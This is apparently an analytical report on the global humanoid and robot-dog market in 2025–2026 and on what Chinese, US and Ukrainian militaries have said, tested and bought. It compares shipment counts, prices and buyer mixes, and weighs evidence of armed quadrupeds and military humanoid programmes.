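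Counts also depend on how each source defines a humanoid. Unitree excludes its wheeled two-armed robots from its humanoid figures. Counterpoint ranks Galbot among the leading humanoid makers, although Galbot's range includes a wheeled two-armed model. Most counts also treat a small classroom humanoid and a full-size factory robot as one unit each. CGTN reports that, by IDC's count, only 1,300 of the roughly 5,200 humanoids AgiBot shipped in 2025 were full-size.

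A maker may also use its own robots to collect data or work in its plants. Morgan Stanley's forecasts exclude internal use, prototypes and trials before an order, according to an article on the Shanghai Stock Exchange's website (2026), but a count of installations could include some of these robots. Most counts treat sales to state data centres as ordinary sales, though they provide little evidence of private demand.

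IDC and Counterpoint differ most over the smaller makers. For the first half of 2026, IDC attributes more than 8,600 shipments to AgiBot and roughly 5,000 to Unitree, which leaves about 11,400 for all other makers (Koetsier, 2026, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share*). Counterpoint attributes 9,700 to AgiBot and more than 7,000 to Unitree, which leaves about 5,300.

"China's share" can mean the share of robots made by Chinese companies or the share bought by Chinese customers. In IDC's figures for the same half-year, Chinese makers supplied 95% of humanoids and Chinese customers bought about 78%. China therefore exported at least 17% of world shipments, or more than 4,000 robots.

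### The forecast of 100,000

Output in 2026 is running well below MIIT's forecast of more than 100,000 humanoids for China. Counterpoint counted about 38,000 shipped worldwide by the end of September. If makers ship as many in the fourth quarter as in the third, the year's total will be around 54,000. That fits Counterpoint's August forecast of more than 50,000 and is a little below Smart Analytics Global's projection of 60,000.

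Makers can build more robots than they ship. If they all built 6,500 robots for every 5,500 they delivered, as Unitree did in 2025, shipments of 54,000 would mean production of about 64,000. MIIT's forecast is therefore probably too high by a third or more, unless the ministry uses a much broader definition. Even by the industry alliance's higher count, makers would have to ship 70,000 in the second half to meet the forecast.

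Other forecasts have been too low. Fortune reported in June that Morgan Stanley expected Chinese humanoid sales of around 28,000 in 2026, and Chinese makers probably passed that number by September. In April, IDC forecast world shipments of 510,000 in 2030, and in September it raised that forecast to more than 750,000.

Humanoids are still a small part of Chinese robot production. MERICS puts China's annual output of industrial robots at 556,000, a figure that probably refers to 2024. The 12,800 humanoids made in 2025 equal 2.3% of that, and even 64,000 humanoids would equal less than an eighth. Most of the industrial robots are fixed machines that do one job precisely, such as assembly or sorting.

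### American output

Tesla, Figure and Agility Robotics each shipped about 150 humanoids in 2025, according to Omdia's figures in China Economic Review's *China's Unitree ships more than 5,500 humanoid robots in 2025*. Their combined total of about 450 was roughly 3.5% of Omdia's world total, and Unitree delivered about 12 times as many as the three companies combined.

Counterpoint's figure for Tesla is much higher. Robotics and Automation News reports that Counterpoint put Tesla's share of 2025 installations at nearly 5%, which would be close to 800 robots. Counterpoint may have included robots that Tesla uses in its own factories, but even then Tesla's output would have been a small fraction of AgiBot's or Unitree's.

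No American company had mass-produced humanoids or quadrupeds by August 2026, Martina reported for Reuters. Tesla is converting a car plant in Fremont, California, to make its Optimus humanoid. HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index* lists Optimus as shipping in 2027.

### Robot dogs

Unitree's prospectus gives sales of 33,294 robot dogs from 2023 to 2025, about six times the number of humanoids. Martina puts robot dog sales in 2025 at 18,000, based on company filings. But Gasgoo gives 17,946 for the first nine months alone, so the full-year total was probably above 20,000.

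Unitree now earns more from humanoids than from quadrupeds. In 2025, humanoids brought in RMB 868 million and quadrupeds RMB 698 million, according to *宇树科技73天过会 人形机器人第一股将至* (Zhang, 2026).

Unitree's rivals in quadrupeds are much smaller. Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that Unitree had 70% of world sales by volume in 2023 and shipped about ten times as many robots as its nearest competitor. They estimate that Deep Robotics had roughly 600 deployments by October 2025. The American company Ghost Robotics has shipped about 1,000 of its Vision 60 robots in total, mostly to military and government customers.

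### Prices

Humanoid prices range from less than a used car to more than a luxury car. The table gives list prices where makers publish them and estimates for the two American humanoids.

| Robot | Type | Price | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unitree R1 Air | Small humanoid | From $4,900 | Modern Robotics & A.I. |
| Unitree G1 | Medium-sized humanoid | $13,500 | Modern Robotics & A.I. |
| EngineAI T800 | Humanoid | From about £20,600 in China | Modern Robotics & A.I. |
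| Unitree H2 | Full-size humanoid | $29,900 | Modern Robotics & A.I. |
| Tesla Optimus | Full-size humanoid | About €25,800 (estimate) | MERICS |
| Boston Dynamics Atlas | Full-size humanoid | Over €120,000 (estimate) | MERICS |
| Unitree Go2 | Quadruped | From $1,600 | Martina |
| Ghost Robotics Vision 60 | Quadruped | From $165,000 | Martina |

The Vision 60 costs about 100 times as much as the cheapest Go2, but the two do different jobs, and Ghost builds its robot for harsh environments. Unitree's larger B series is a closer match and sells for less than $100,000 in the United States.

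Koetsier, citing IDC data, reports that the average humanoid across all makers cost just under $30,000 in the first half of 2026, down from around $37,000 a year earlier. That is well below MERICS' Chinese average of RMB 300,000 to 500,000. IDC's average includes many small robots for schools and performances, so it is a poor guide to what a factory would pay.

Unitree's average price fell much faster, from RMB 593,400 in 2023 to RMB 167,600 in 2025, according to eWeek's *Humanoid Robots Go Public*. Much of the drop reflects a change of product, since Unitree sold five full-size H1s in 2023 and introduced the smaller G1 in 2024.

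The average has probably fallen again. Unitree's revenue rose 56% in the first nine months of 2026, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026), while Counterpoint's figures imply that its humanoid shipments roughly tripled over the same period, from 3,551 to about 11,000. Unless Counterpoint's count is too high, Unitree must be earning much less per robot.

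### Who buys them

Most humanoids are still used for research, robot training or entertainment. In 2025, more than 85% went to performances, education, data collection and guided tours, according to IDC, with entertainment the largest use. In the first half of 2026, about 69% of shipments went to laboratories, classrooms, stages and government data centres, down from 83.8% a year earlier.

Counterpoint's breakdown for the same half-year is similar. More than 60% of shipments went to entertainment, data production and research combined, roughly 19% to service and guidance, 13% to manufacturing and 5% to logistics. Applied to 22,000 robots, these shares give about 2,900 for factories and 1,100 for warehouses worldwide.

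Smart Analytics Global puts industrial and commercial uses at more than 70% of shipments. The figures are compatible if the firm counts robots that dance in shopping centres as commercial.

Shares of revenue differ from shares of units because factory robots cost more. In 2025, manufacturing accounted for 17% of humanoid sales revenue, entertainment for 26% and data production for 22% (Counterpoint Research's *Chinese Enterprises Leading Global Commercialization Wave of Humanoid Robots*).

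The leading makers have different customers:

- Unitree sells mainly to researchers. Research and education provided 73.6% of its humanoid revenue in its filing. About 80% of its quadrupeds in 2024 went to research, education and consumers, and the rest did industrial jobs such as inspection and firefighting, according to Chen, in *Unitree Technology plans IPO filing in Q4*.
- AgiBot supplies many of the robots that Chinese companies rent out for performances. It says more than 1,000 of its robots work in Chinese factories, out of more than 20,000 robots sold, or about 5%.
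- UBTech concentrates on car and electronics factories. Its 921 full-size humanoids in the first half of 2026 brought in RMB 590 million, including services.
- Galbot has deployed more than 1,200 robots, including in about 200 shops, according to one of its executives.

Customers can rent a humanoid for an event without paying the full purchase price. Rentals make it harder to judge demand from shipments, because a robot shipped to a rental company counts even if few people hire it.

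The mix shifted again in the third quarter, when parks, shops and public venues accounted for most of the growth, according to Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026). AgiBot expects to have about 1,000 robots at the Chimelong theme parks by the end of the year. UBTech's share rose to 19.8%, which means it shipped roughly 3,200 humanoids in three months, after about 1,000 in the previous six. It recently added a line for reception and guidance work.

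### Demand without the state

None of these breakdowns separates state buyers from private ones. A "research" sale may go to a public university or a private laboratory, and a "manufacturing" sale may go to a state company that has been told to try robots. A precise estimate of private demand isn't possible, but the figures set some limits on it.

Customers outside China bought about 22% of humanoids in the first half of 2026, or roughly 5,500 by IDC's count. At least a fifth of the market therefore doesn't depend on Chinese state buyers, although Chinese state subsidies may have made these robots cheaper. Private entertainment companies, shops and factories in China add an unknown amount to that share.

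Robot dogs have the firmest private demand. Unitree sold 2,403 of them in 2022, before MIIT issued its humanoid policy, and most of its later buyers were researchers and consumers. Knuhtsen and colleagues conclude from the cost of the parts that Unitree does not sell its robot dogs at a loss.

Demand for humanoids as workers is the weakest. Factories and warehouses took roughly 4,000 in the first half of 2026, but that total includes pilots and purchases by state companies, so the number that private firms bought because the robots save money must be smaller. Demand for robots to collect data is also fragile. Companies and governments buy these robots to train better ones, and they will keep doing so only if other customers eventually buy the better robots.

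The state probably accounts for a large part of Chinese demand. Without state demand, the industry would survive, but it would probably be smaller and sell mainly research robots, entertainment robots and robot dogs.

### Is there overcapacity?

There are too many humanoid makers for the present market. Five companies shipped 85% of the world's humanoids in the third quarter of 2026, which left about 2,400 for all the others. China alone has more than 200 makers, according to an El País report that Modern Robotics & A.I. cites. If about 195 of them split those 2,400 robots equally, each would have shipped about 12 in three months.

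The evidence that the leading companies build robots they can't sell is weaker. *Unitree IPO shows a real hardware business* (Hernández Dalas, 2026) reports that Unitree produced 3,701 humanoids in the first nine months of 2025 and sold 3,551, or 96%. The company's full-year figures imply that it produced about 2,800 more in the last quarter and delivered about 1,950, or 70%. This left more undelivered robots in stock, but many of them probably had buyers waiting, because Unitree also reported more orders than deliveries.

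Unitree's profits are also evidence against a glut at the top of the market. Its profit margin rose to nearly 60% as its prices fell, eWeek reports, and its net profit for the first nine months of 2026 was RMB 387 million. A company dumping unsold stock would normally see its margin shrink.

The rest of 2026 could be harder. The Wire China argues that finding enough customers will be more difficult than building the robots. Investors have also become more cautious. Funding for the sector fell from RMB 35.4 billion in June to RMB 8.7 billion in October, according to Caixin figures in Modern Robotics & A.I. In September, the humanoid maker Leju suspended its plans to list on the stock market. Fine Motion also withdrew its listing application. The research firm GGII expects at least 15% of Chinese humanoid makers to fail or be taken over within three years.

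## What has China's military said, tested and bought?

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), have published many ideas about humanoid robots, demonstrated a few machines and tried to buy at least one. They have gone further with four-legged robots, which soldiers now take into exercises, sometimes with weapons on board. There is no public evidence of an armed humanoid in an operational PLA unit.

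Much of what outsiders know about the Chinese military's work on humanoids comes from a September 2026 Reuters investigation by Eduardo Baptista. It drew on more than 100 Chinese procurement notices, academic studies, patents, official publications, government records and defence-company documents. According to these records, military institutions are testing humanoids against battlefield requirements, looking for robots and training technology to buy, and studying how humanoids might work alongside troops. The work sped up in 2025 and 2026 and focused on perception, object handling and training data.

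Baptista found no sign that the PLA had deployed an armed humanoid with an operational unit. Public documents can't rule out a deployment, because armies keep some purchases secret, and China's defence ministry did not respond to Reuters. But Chinese state media often show the PLA's new robots, even prototypes, so an armed humanoid in service would probably have appeared on television.

The table gives the highest of the four rungs of evidence that each item has clearly reached.

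| Item | Date | Highest clear rung |
|---|---|---|
| Articles on humanoids in the PLA's newspaper | 2025 and 2026 | Stated interest |
| Military university's model of robots clearing a building | August 2025 | Stated interest |
| Tenders for a humanoid and for a perception and handling system | May and September 2025 | Stated interest (purchase unconfirmed) |
| Data collection system for humanoids | June 2026 | Stated interest (with a budget) |
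| Fuxi, a humanoid from the state arms maker Norinco | August 2026 | Stated interest |
| Military university's robot competition | June 2025 | Test, in simulated tasks |
| Humanoid that copies its operator's movements | 2025 | Test, as a demonstration |
| "Humanoid robot soldier" at the Zhuhai airshow | December 2026 | Test, of a prototype |
| Robot dog with a rifle in an exercise with Cambodia | May 2024 | Test |
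| "Robot wolf" quadrupeds | 2024 to 2026 | Test (purchase likely) |

### What PLA writers argue

Baptista reports that Chinese interest in military humanoids began to grow in 2024. That year the Academy of Military Sciences and the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), the PLA's leading research university, held a defence-technology forum with a session on the subject. Since then, writers in PLA Daily, the military's official newspaper, have discussed what humanoids could do in a war.

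The most ambitious of these articles, published in July 2025, argued that the missions of humanoids could eventually move "from supporting combat toward primary combat". It also discussed how a robot might receive authority to fire on a living target that a person had verified. Whether such a robot would be an autonomous weapon depends on what the person verifies. A person who confirms each target just before the shot is still choosing whom to attack, but if the person only approves a type of target in advance, the robot selects the individuals itself.

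A PLA Daily analysis from the same month, probably the same article, has a much more cautious side. *China's military mouthpiece warns of 'moral pitfalls' of humanoid fighters* (Dang) reports that its three writers, Yuan Yi, Ma Ye and Yue Shiguang, called military humanoids the most humanlike weapons so far. They warned that large-scale use could lead to "indiscriminate killings and accidental deaths", and in turn to legal charges and moral condemnation. They also wrote that such robots "clearly violate" the first of the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human being. They called for "ethical and legal research". Red Hot Cyber's *China calls for ethical and legal review of military humanoid robots* (2025) presents this as an urgent call by China, but it came from three individuals whose affiliations the newspaper did not give.

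Other writers are more enthusiastic. OODA Loop's *Humanoid robots are leading the charge into intelligent warfare* summarises a PLA Daily commentary under the name Li Qi, again without a title or credentials. Li pointed to Tiangong Ultra, the robot that won Beijing's first humanoid half-marathon, as proof that two legs are an advantage in ruins and on staircases. But the race tested endurance and steady running on a road, so it is weak evidence that the robot could climb over rubble.

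Another commentary in the newspaper suggested that humanoids could play a supporting role by delivering supplies, treating the wounded and repairing equipment, according to eeNews Europe's *China raises the spectre of the Terminator robot*. Treating wounds and repairing equipment take skilled hands, which are the weakest part of today's humanoids. Carrying supplies is more realistic, although a wheeled vehicle can usually carry more.

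In a November 2025 commentary, Wang Yonghua, a researcher at the Academy of Military Sciences, wrote that humanoids still had unsolved problems with movement, perception and intelligence. Wang wrote that they would become widespread military systems only after technical breakthroughs, cheaper manufacturing and industrial-scale production. If all that happened, "humanoid robots will stream onto the battlefield". China's civilian industry is already working on two of these conditions, cost and scale.

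In August 2026, two days after the World Humanoid Robot Games ended in Beijing, PLA Daily urged researchers to move new technology faster from laboratories to military training grounds for robotic "combatants".

These PLA Daily articles are good evidence of interest in humanoids, since the editors would hardly print so many on a subject that the leadership wanted to keep quiet. But the articles aren't doctrine, which is the official guidance on how to fight. China's military leadership issues doctrine, much of it in documents that outsiders never see. The editors have printed hopes, warnings and technical doubts, and a signed article doesn't oblige any unit to train with a robot or buy one. If humanoids entered doctrine, outsiders would probably see repeat purchases, specialist training and units with robots among their standard equipment.

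Military propaganda is even weaker evidence. In December 2025 the PLA's Eastern Theater Command, which would lead operations against Taiwan, released an AI-generated montage of humanoids, quadrupeds and other robots overwhelming the island's defences. The montage was meant to intimidate and is not evidence of what robots the command owns.

### A modelled assault and a university competition

The most detailed Chinese plan for using humanoids in combat comes from researchers at NUDT's test centre in Xi'an. In an August 2025 paper, described by Baptista, they modelled an attack on an enemy-held building. Six "combat robots", which could be humanoids, robot dogs or unmanned vehicles, are split between two assault teams and work with ground troops to clear the building floor by floor and room by room.

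The paper's model uses equipment that its authors expected to be available within five to ten years, between 2030 and 2035. It therefore describes a force that the PLA does not have, and it depends on a forecast about the machines. In late 2026, humanoids fail at about half of the household tasks they attempt in unfamiliar rooms, even without enemy fire. The model also allows a choice between three types of robot, so the PLA could build such a force without any humanoids.

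The researchers did not specify which weapons the robots would carry, what rules would govern their use of force, or how they would deal with civilians. Each omission could change the result of a real assault:

- **Weapons.** A heavy weapon drains the battery faster, and its recoil makes it harder for a two-legged robot to keep its balance. A light one may not be much use against defenders behind walls.
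- **Rules of engagement.** A robot that needs a person's approval for every shot also needs a radio link that works through concrete. Each request takes time, and the delay could be fatal for the soldiers following it into a room.
- **Civilians.** Soldiers fighting in a city have to expect residents in the building. A team that checks who is in each room moves more slowly than one that treats everyone inside as an enemy.

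The paper is evidence that military researchers are working out how robots and soldiers could fight together. It cannot establish that the tactic would work or be lawful.

NUDT had already invited teams to try simpler tasks at a university competition in June 2025. In one event, which simulated "infiltration behind enemy lines", robots had to enter an area, map it and locate targets. Another covered routine work at a military base, including identity checks, discipline inspections and security patrols. NUDT described the competition partly as a proving ground that would help humanoids "move toward the battlefield".

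The competition counts as a test because a military institution chose the tasks and put robots through them, but it was a modest one. The task was simulated, and an event like this ranks the entrants without showing whether any of them meets a military standard. The base patrols are the more plausible early use because a guard's route is the same every night and a robot that falls over can wait for help.

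### What the PLA has tried to buy

In May 2025 the PLA issued a tender for a humanoid robot, including installation and technical training. Four months later, a buyer whose notice listed an NUDT email address sought an "embodied humanoid robot intelligent perception and dexterous operation system", meaning a humanoid system that could recognise objects and handle them skilfully.

Baptista could not determine whether anyone had won either tender, or which robots a winner might have supplied. The tenders are therefore weaker evidence than a purchase, but stronger than a newspaper article, because an institution had decided what it wanted and asked companies to offer it. The May buyer's request for technical training suggests that it expected its own staff to operate the robot, probably for research.

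In June 2026 the PLA budgeted about $300,000 for a system to collect and label data for humanoids. The data come from cameras, radar and motion sensors, and include information about the terrain a robot could cross. Civilian training grounds in China mostly record work in factories, shops and homes. An army needs recordings of mud, trenches and broken stairs, which no commercial customer has much reason to pay for. The data system is therefore a better sign of military intent than the robot tender, since a university can buy a humanoid for almost any research.

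$300,000 is a small sum. It would buy about ten humanoids at the average price in the first half of 2026, which was just under $30,000. One robot firm's founder has said that training data for a single civilian application used to cost tens of millions of RMB, while the PLA's sum is roughly RMB 2.1 million. The comparison isn't exact, because the PLA's figure covers a system for collecting data and may leave out the wages of the people who use it. Still, the amount suggests a research project rather than preparation for a large force.

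These documents are a more reliable guide to the PLA's interests than to its spending. Some military purchases never appear in public notices, and a military laboratory can borrow a robot, build one or work with a civilian university that owns several.

### Humanoids on show

At the 12th International Army Cadets Week in Nanjing, the PLA showed defence representatives from 13 countries a humanoid robot that copied the movements of a person wearing a light motion-sensing device, NextGenDefense reports. The PLA did not disclose when it might produce the robot or what else the robot could do. The other exhibits had more obvious uses. They were a bomb disposal robot that takes spoken commands and a mine-clearing vehicle that uses AI to recognise buried explosives.

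The humanoid copies a person, so it is teleoperated, although NextGenDefense introduced it as a possible step beyond robots that only follow their code. Teleoperation lets an army use humanoids before anyone has solved autonomy, and it keeps the operator away from danger. But each robot needs one trained operator the whole time it works, so a force of these robots would not need fewer soldiers.

Norinco, a Chinese state-owned defence group, presented a full-size humanoid called Fuxi in August 2026. Global Times' *NORINCO to debut Fuxi special-purpose humanoid robot* (2026) lists its intended jobs as all-weather reconnaissance, patrols and work in hazardous areas. Company materials also list sentry duty. Norinco also offers a teleoperation system that lets a person control the robot's movements in real time.

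Fuxi has reached only the stage of stated interest. The list of jobs comes from the manufacturer, which has an obvious reason to make it long. There is no confirmed PLA order, and Norinco also exports weapons, so a product it exhibits may be meant for foreign buyers. Even so, Fuxi differs from a civilian humanoid that an officer admires, because an arms company developed it for security work from the start.

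The state aircraft maker Aviation Industry Corporation of China also showed a humanoid, Fengxing-001, at the World Robot Conference in Beijing that month. According to Global Times' *Chinese firms showcase robots' potential in aviation, security and military applications* (2026), several companies there were exploring security and military-related uses for humanoids and quadrupeds. They exhibited alongside civilian makers such as Unitree, UBTech and AgiBot.

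A more openly military humanoid followed. People's Daily Online's *中国の人型ロボット兵士が初公開へ* (2026) announced that a Chinese "humanoid robot soldier" would make its first public appearance at the Zhuhai airshow from 7 to 13 December. State television had already broadcast footage of it. China.com's *中国人形机器兵亮相航展 展现无人化作战新力量* (2026) describes the robot as slightly taller than the television reporter, with camouflage-like colouring and the ability to wear a helmet and a tactical chest rig. Xinhua's *Chinese-made humanoid robot soldiers make debut at Airshow China* (2026) confirmed the appearance on the opening day.

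The fullest description of the robot is in iNews24's *포복하고 늑대로봇과 협업...中, 휴머노이드 병사 공개* (2026). The film crew recorded it crouching, crawling and taking part in a mock battle alongside three four-legged "robot wolves" at a Chinese weapons test range. State television said that a robot with human proportions can use the facilities and equipment people already have. Developers have made prototypes for combat engineering, reconnaissance and defence against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. iNews24 mentions body armour but no gun, and says there is no information on whether any combat unit has received the robot.

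TGRT Haber's *Çin insansı robot askerini sergiledi! 'Robot kurtlar' ile görev yapabiliyor* (2026) reports that an operator can also control this humanoid through wearable devices, and that it copies the operator's movements in real time. A person may therefore have directed every crawl and turn in the footage.

*China Unveils Military Humanoid Robot Designed to Take On Soldiers' Duties* (The Intellectualist, 2026) attributes the robot to Norinco. It cites the South Korean newspaper Chosun Ilbo for the robot's name, Dasheng, which comes from a title of the Monkey King in Chinese literature. It is unclear whether Dasheng is a new machine or a version of Fuxi.

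*China Pamerkan Robot Tentara Humanoid, Siap Bertugas dalam 3 Tahun Lagi* (Putra, 2026) describes the 170 cm robot as a prototype that should be ready for use in two to three years, which would be late 2028 or 2029. That is earlier than the NUDT researchers expected the equipment for their assault force. Both dates could be right if "ready" means that the robot can inspect a contaminated building under remote control, which is much easier than fighting through a defended one.

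### Robot dogs and robot wolves

The PLA has used robot dogs in field exercises since at least May 2024, when China and Cambodia held the Golden Dragon exercise. Chinese state television showed a remotely controlled robot dog with an automatic rifle on its back leading infantry into a mock building. Observers identified the robots as Unitree models from their shape. Unitree has denied selling to the Chinese military, but a buyer can get a commercial robot dog without buying it directly from the manufacturer.

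The footage is good evidence that the PLA had fitted a rifle to a robot dog and tried it with troops, but it shows little about how well the weapon works. A short film made for television doesn't measure accuracy from a moving robot, reload time or the range of the radio link, all of which matter in combat. The footage is also not evidence of an autonomous weapon, since a person controlled the robot.

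Later accounts have confused this machine with another. ZeroHedge's *Watch Chinese Military Unveils Robot Murder Wolves*, a sensational article that other sites have reposted, describes a rifle-armed "robotic wolf" that debuted at the 2024 Zhuhai airshow and then went to Cambodia. It could not have gone to the 2024 exercise after the airshow, because the exercise took place in May, about six months earlier. The same article reports that in the 2025 exercise a flying drone with an assault rifle gave covering fire to ground troops.

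"Robot wolf" is the Chinese name for a military quadruped that attracted wide attention at the 2024 airshow. Huanqiu, a Chinese news site, describes wolves that operate in packs, carry different loads and support infantry on difficult ground. One robot in a pack can scout while others carry ammunition or weapons. The wolves appeared in China's military parade on 3 September 2025, which shows that the military has some of them and wants the world to know, but not what they can do on difficult ground.

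By 2026 the robot wolves were being used in more demanding exercises. China.com's *机器狼扛着单兵火箭筒冲上滩头！* (2026) describes a July landing drill in which a wolf carried a shoulder-fired rocket launcher onto a beach. Reaching the beach is an achievement, because wet sand and salt water are hard on motors and joints. But the report doesn't describe the wolf aiming or firing the launcher, which is much harder than carrying it.

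In August 2026, China Military Online published footage of army troops training with robot dogs and drones under the headline *Unmanned Equipment Deployed in Combat Training*. "Deployed" here means only that the soldiers used the equipment in an exercise.

The PLA has probably bought quadrupeds, since its troops have used them in repeated exercises, but contracts, prices and quantities are not public. Some units may also train with the robots regularly enough to have reached the deployment rung, but footage of separate exercises can't confirm this. Outsiders would need to know that the same unit kept its robots between exercises and had soldiers assigned to operate and repair them.

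The PLA's greater progress with quadrupeds makes practical sense, because four legs are more stable than two and a rifle or camera fits on a flat back. Juo-Min Chou, a researcher at a Taiwanese defence institute, told Reuters that quadruped, tracked or wheeled robots would generally be cheaper and easier to deploy in large numbers for simple reconnaissance and supply missions. Chou thinks humanoids could become useful in buildings, tunnels and ships if their balance, perception and endurance improve.

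### Claims of large orders

In its investigation, Reuters found only one tender for a complete robot, and it was for a single humanoid. Yet some reports give the impression that China is already assembling a robot army, including the Daily Wire's *China readies vast army of humanoid military robots*, which relies on the Reuters investigation. The article also treats boxing matches at the Beijing games as a sign of the robots' potential in hand-to-hand combat, though boxing a padded opponent in a ring is a poor test of fighting an armed soldier.

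Pictures add to the confusion. NextGenDefense illustrated its article on the Nanjing demonstration with rows of identical white humanoids. The caption says that they are UBTech robots and that the image is representative, but someone who sees it on social media without the caption could easily take it for a PLA formation. The Eastern Theater Command's AI-generated montage creates the same risk, and it carries more authority because it comes from a military source.

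No public contract or tender supports the claim that the PLA has ordered thousands of humanoids. An order of 10,000 would be hard to hide because it would equal about a quarter of all humanoids shipped worldwide in the first nine months of 2026. At $30,000 each, it would cost $300 million, or 1,000 times the budget for the PLA's data system.

Sales figures for the first half of 2026 are consistent with this. In Counterpoint's breakdown, civilian uses account for at least 97% of the 22,000 robots shipped, which leaves at most about 660 for every other use. The PLA could still have bought more than that, because a sale to a military university may count as research and a sale to a military data centre as data production. Purchases of dozens or even hundreds of robots could therefore go unnoticed, but thousands would be much harder to miss, especially since investors and foreign governments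 already closely scrutinise the leading makers' sales to research customers.

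## What have the United States, Ukraine and other countries tested and bought?

Outside China, too, there is more evidence of military use for robot dogs than for humanoids. American forces have bought four-legged robots and probably use some of them routinely. With humanoids, the US Army has gone no further than a competition to find out what companies can build. An American start-up sent two humanoids to Ukraine for a trial in February 2026, though the company describes this as a deployment.

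| Item | Date | Highest clear rung |
|---|---|---|
| Ghost Robotics' Vision 60 robot dogs | Up to August 2026 | Purchase (deployment likely) |
| US Army waiver to buy two Unitree Go2 robot dogs | September 2023 | Stated interest (purchase unconfirmed) |
| US Marines' rocket launcher on a Unitree Go1 | September 2023 | Test |
| US Army competition for "militarized" humanoids | August 2025 to September 2026 | Test |
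| Foundation's research contracts with the US military | Reported in 2026 | Test, by the company's account |
| Two Phantom MK-1 humanoids in Ukraine | February 2026 | Test |
| Mykhailo Fedorov's "Army of Robots" in Ukraine | September 2026 | Stated interest |

### Robot dogs in American hands

Ghost Robotics' sales are the strongest evidence that armed forces buy legged robots. The company has sold roughly 1,000 Vision 60s, mostly to military and government customers, for surveillance and searches. Martina reports that its first customer was the Navy Special Warfare Command, which oversees the SEAL teams. At $165,000 each, 1,000 robots would have brought in about $165 million over the company's lifetime. Tyndall Air Force Base in Florida has also received robot dogs for security work, and a robot that patrols a base every night counts as deployed. According to Martina, walking robots are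 not yet widely used on battlefields.

LIG Defense & Aerospace, a South Korean arms company, took control of Ghost, an important American supplier, in 2024 by buying 60% of it for $240 million. That price values the whole company at $400 million. The purchase isn't evidence that South Korea's army uses Ghost's robots.

American troops have tried Chinese robot dogs as well. In September 2023 the Army obtained a waiver from rules favouring American-made products to buy two Unitree Go2s. In its procurement records, the Army described the robots as crucial tools and said American makers didn't offer enough alternatives "of a satisfactory quality". Reuters could not establish whether the Army bought them.

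Later that month, US Marines attached a rocket launcher to a Unitree Go1 in an exercise so they could fire it remotely. This was eight months before Chinese state television showed a Unitree-type robot dog with a rifle in the exercise with Cambodia, so the Chinese footage wasn't the first public case of soldiers arming one of these robots. The Marines' exercise isn't evidence of an autonomous weapon, and it doesn't show whether such a small robot could carry a launcher across rough ground and still hit a target.

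### The US Army's competition

The US Army describes its aims for humanoids more openly than the PLA does. In 2025 it launched a contest inviting companies to develop prototype "militarized humanoids" that can work alongside soldiers (Hepburn, *xTechHumanoid competition militarizes humanoid technology for Soldiers*, 2025). The Army ran the contest with the Humanoid Community of Collaboration, a group that works on humanoids across the US military. The group dates from December 2023 (Sun Media, *美國陸軍機器人競賽評選贏家 推進人形科技軍事探索*, 2026). Baptista dates the growth in Chinese military interest from 2024, so the American effort isn't simply a reaction to the Chinese one.

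Baptista lists the jobs the Army had in mind: reconnaissance, security, clearing obstacles, handling hazardous materials, and attack and defence in towns. *Army xTechHumanoid Competition Highlights Aptima's Fully Autonomous Robot Mobility Research* (2026) adds bomb disposal and logistics. Some of these jobs, such as inspecting a suspicious object, allow a robot to move slowly under remote control, but fighting through a town is far beyond any humanoid available today.

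Companies first submitted a five-page paper. Up to ten finalists would receive $25,000 each and then compete for up to two prizes of $75,000 for complete humanoids and up to three of $30,000 for subsystems such as sensors or batteries. The maximum comes to:

10 × $25,000 + 2 × $75,000 + 3 × $30,000 = $490,000

The government may also award one or more winners follow-on contracts worth up to $1.25 million in total, but it doesn't have to. If it paid every prize and spent the full amount on contracts, the total would be $1.74 million. That is about six times the PLA's budget for its humanoid data system, though both sums are trivial for a large army.

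The Army received 103 proposals and chose ten finalists, nine of which demonstrated their technology at the Marine Corps base in Quantico, Virginia, on 9 and 10 September 2026. The schedule in NCMS's *Joint Summit Robotics in Sustainment 9* gave each company about 70 minutes for its demonstration, pitch and questions. That is long enough to show that a robot can do a task, but too short to measure how often it would break down over a month of use in wet weather.

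The Army named five winners on 11 September, according to Targeted News Service. InternetUA's *Військові США обрали найкращих бойових роботів-гуманоїдів* (2026) describes what each one built:

- The Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, a non-profit research institute, entered a complete humanoid with impact-resistant actuators and ballistic protection.
- ACEs Group built a power system that stores energy for humanoids.
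- Hydroplane built light, compact generators for places that are hard to supply.
- RAS Labs built fingertip sensors that detect pressure, the shape of an object and whether it is slipping.
- Velocity Explorations wrote software that turns verified information and a commander's intent into specific actions for a robot.

Only one of the five winners is a whole robot. The rules allowed two prizes for complete humanoids and no more than three for subsystems, so the Army must either have changed the rules or counted one of the other four entries as a complete system. Two of the winning parts supply power, and the Humanoid Community of Collaboration plans to work next on the power and energy limits that could hold back humanoids and other robots in the field, where a patrol may be hours from a charger.

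The winning humanoid, Alex, has 29 joints and uses "quasi-direct drive" actuators, according to TechSpot's *US Army backs humanoid robot with ballistic protection for future battlefield missions* (2026). These actuators have little gearing, like the ones in Unitree's robot dogs. Alex combines AI with human control, so an operator can take over the parts of a job the software can't manage.

The competition counts as a test, though a modest one, because military experts watched the machines at a military range. The accounts of the results don't include scores, distances or failure rates. Alex Miller, the Army's chief technology officer, calls xTech a way of "surveying the industry landscape", which doesn't commit the Army to buying anything. Terrill (2026) concludes in *US Army competition explores military uses for humanoid robots* that "they're still a long way off from mass-producing Terminators".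 A follow-on contract would be better evidence of what the Army wants, particularly if it pays for a complete robot.

Hepburn writes that the competition will inform the Army's doctrine, training and force structure. A military meeting held alongside it, on using robots in supply and repair, was meant to steer the services' spending on humanoids. Military humanoids may therefore be used in depots and workshops well before they are used on city streets. Depots and workshops have flat floors and charging points, and a robot that fails there doesn't put a patrol at risk.

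### Foundation's $24 million

The competition's rules excluded companies that already had government contracts for related work, which may be why the schedule didn't include Foundation Future Industries, the best-known American maker of military humanoids. The San Francisco start-up, founded in 2024, moved from factory robots to military ones. Its humanoid is called Phantom.

Foundation puts its Pentagon research contracts at roughly $24 million across the Army, Navy and Air Force, according to Hoodline's *Eric Trump's Robot Army* (2026). That would be nearly 14 times the maximum total payout of the Army's competition. Ukrinform's *US start-up plans to send new humanoid military robots to Ukraine* reports that the contracts cover feasibility tests in inspection, logistics and weapons handling. In such contracts, the military is paying to find out whether a robot could do a job, not ordering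 robots.

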